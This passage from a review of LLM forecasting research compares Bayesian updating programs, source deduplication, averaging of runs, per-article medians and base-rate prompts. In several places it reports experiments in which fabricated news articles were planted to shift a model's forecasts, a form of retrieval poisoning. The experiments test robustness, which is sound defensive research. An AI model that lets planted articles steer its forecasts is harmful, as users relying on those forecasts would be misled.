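The program had a worse starting point because it began at 50% on data questions, although it began at the market price on market questions. Some data questions ask whether someone will have developed a vaccine for a particular disease within a few months, and a model can predict without searching that the answer is almost certainly no. A model making its own update can use that background knowledge at any step, but in the program it could affect the estimate only through the typicality ratings.

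The rating scale also limits how far each search can move the estimate, so a procedure like this is bound to underreact to strong evidence. The most one-sided ratings possible, 10 and 0, give a likelihood ratio of 21, which tempering at 0.35 reduces to 2.9. No single search can raise a 50% estimate above 74%, and going from 50% to 2% would take at least four searches with the most extreme ratings. Even an official announcement that settled the question would change the odds by at most a factor of 2.9.

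Typicality also differs from probability. If a bank denies rumours that it is about to fail, a model might rate the denial 8 for how typical it is of a failing bank and 6 for a sound bank, since a sound bank facing a false rumour would also deny it. But sound banks rarely have to issue such denials, so the true likelihood ratio could be 10 or more.

Murphy's program takes over a step that models can often do themselves. *From Prompts to Posteriors* found that reasoning models combine evidence almost perfectly when the prompt states the likelihoods. It also revisited BED-LLM, a framework that fixes much of the probability model externally on the assumption that language models update badly. It found that recent reasoning models reached comparable results when they did the whole update themselves. The difficult part of forecasting from news is judging how strong the evidence in a report is,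 and the program leaves that to the model, in a form that discards much of the model's information.

### What the heavy discount means

A best α of 0.35 means that the program did best when it reduced the weight of the evidence by almost two-thirds. An obvious reason is that search results overlap, since nine searches about one event will often return articles that draw on the same sources. At α = 0.35, nine searches count as about three independent ones. Clemen and Winkler's formula for correlated sources gives about the same number when the searches' errors have a correlation of 0.23, which is quite plausible for news.

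Overlap is probably only part of the reason. In the better versions, the prompt included the earlier evidence and told the model to judge only what the new results added. If the model had done this perfectly, its ratings would already have accounted for overlap and the best α would have been 1. Either the model still counted repeated information as new, or its ratings overstated the evidence for some other reason. Random errors in the ratings would also favor a low α.

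Showing the model the earlier evidence seemed to help in some versions, though the pattern is suggestive at best. The best α was 0.05 when the model rated the results alone and 0.35 when it also saw the record. But the best α was zero when the model saw all the earlier results in full, perhaps because the results of a single search averaged more than 7,500 characters.

A single discount is crude because it treats the tenth copy of a rumour and the first report of a court ruling alike. In *LEAP*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) try to remove the copies instead. Their system shows the model each piece of evidence without the others and asks how strongly it supports each possible answer. The model also labels the family of sources that the item comes from. The program keeps one item from each family and does the rest of the calculation with Bayes' theorem, using a tempered formula like Murphy's.

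Keeping only one item per family discards too much evidence unless the others are copies with no original reporting. By the same formula, three reports with a correlation of 0.3 are worth about 1.9 independent ones, so keeping only one loses almost half of the evidence.

Chen and colleagues report that, with several models, their system did better on most measures of accuracy and calibration than a model that read all the same evidence in one prompt. This only partly conflicts with Murphy's result. Their system starts from a better prior, based on historical data where these exist and otherwise usually on the model's own estimate before it sees any evidence. The baseline was also different, since Murphy's model revised its belief after each search instead of reading everything at once. Chen and colleagues' benchmark also includes fact-finding tasks as well as forecasts.

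Together, the two results suggest that formal Bayesian updating can help when the prior is sensible and the program removes duplicates, but nobody has tested Chen and colleagues' method against Murphy's on the same questions. A practical advantage of Chen and colleagues' program is that it adds up separate contributions, so a user can delete one article, recompute the forecast and see exactly how much it changed.

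### Averaging several runs

Averaging is the simplest way to steady a forecast. It reduces noise, the part of the error that changes from run to run, but it can't correct a bias that all the runs share. For the Brier score, the benefit has an exact size:

average score of the runs = score of the average forecast + variance between the runs

In the WorldAtlas example, the five runs had an average forecast of 57% and a standard deviation of 20 points. Averaging improved the Brier score from about 0.36 to 0.32, still worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have scored. Most of the error remained because the other four runs, which averaged about 64%, all favored the wrong outcome. The run that ended at 28% would have scored 0.08, but nobody could have known in advance which run to trust.

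Murphy found that averaging more runs improved accuracy, and that averaging log-odds instead of probabilities improved it slightly more. More elaborate methods added nothing. When Murphy tuned a formula that could pull the average towards 50%, the best setting was not to pull it. A standard recalibration of the final forecasts also gave no clear gain for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both corrections should have helped if that model's averaged forecasts had been consistently too extreme. However, a model that overreacts on some questions and underreacts on others could produce the same results.

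Asking for several estimates in one answer imitates averaging without requiring separate runs. Jhang's request for five weighted estimates reduced the share of answers at 0% or 100% by between 6.5 and 39 percentage points, depending on the model. It also shrank the average update, hardly at all in the best case but by 13.7 points in the worst, a large loss when updates averaged between 16 and 29 points. In 14 of the 15 configurations, letting the model weight its own estimates preserved more of the update than taking a plain average of the five. Unlike averaging separate runs, this method can make a model react less to all evidence, including evidence that warrants a large update.

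### One forecast per article

If a model's probability rises with the number of articles it reads, showing it only one article at a time may help. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang had Qwen2.5-7B make a separate forecast from each article, plus one without any news, and took the median. The Brier score improved from 0.250 to 0.222.

Most of the improvement came from reducing bias rather than noise. The ordinary system already took the median of five forecasts, and two complete runs of it differed by only 6 points on average. If those differences followed a bell curve, noise contributed about 0.003 to the Brier score, so removing it entirely could account for about a tenth of the improvement. Lu and Zhang attribute the gain to forecasts no longer rising with the number of articles.

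The method also limits the influence of a single misleading report. When the researchers planted one fabricated article, the ordinary system's forecast moved by 13 points and the median by only 3. When they planted five, which could outnumber the genuine articles, the median moved by 13 points.

The drawback of taking the median is that evidence no longer accumulates. In the earlier example of five articles that would each raise a 10% forecast to 25%, the median stays at 25% even if the articles are independent and together justify 96%. Taking the median assumes that every article repeats the others, so it prevents overreaction to repetition but underreacts when independent articles corroborate each other.

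### Prompts that stress base rates

Lu and Zhang got a larger improvement, from 0.250 to 0.184, with two changes. They told Qwen that most questions of this kind resolve "no", that it should weigh base rates heavily, and that news coverage of a possibility is not evidence that it will happen. They also selected articles more strictly, keeping at most five instead of ten. Because they made both changes at once, we can't tell how much each contributed.

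Almost nine-tenths of the improvement came from lower forecasts overall. Only 15% of the events happened, so lowering the average forecast from 49% to 39% reduced the part of the Brier score due to the average error from 0.116 to 0.058. The forecasts were still too high, and they remained less accurate than Qwen's forecasts without any news (Brier score 0.159) or a constant forecast of 15% (0.127).

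The prompt worked partly because it gave the model accurate information about these questions. The same instruction would make forecasts worse on a set of questions where most events happened. The prompt also lowered the forecasts without making them less sensitive to news. Five fabricated articles in favor of "yes" raised the forecasts by 29 points with this prompt, compared with 21.5 with the ordinary version. This may be because the stricter selection removed more of the genuine articles, so the fabricated ones made up a larger share of what the model read.

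Other attempts to improve updating through prompting have mostly been disappointing. Murphy cites a study in which Schoenegger and colleagues tested 38 prompts on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. Most prompts made almost no difference to the forecasts, and those that asked for explicit Bayesian reasoning made them worse.

Giving the model a good numerical prior can work better than telling it to respect base rates, but only if the number adds information. In Murphy's own tests, including the market price substantially improved forecasts on market questions. Including historical base rates, such as how often a share price had risen, had a negligible effect on data questions because the model could find more specific data by searching.
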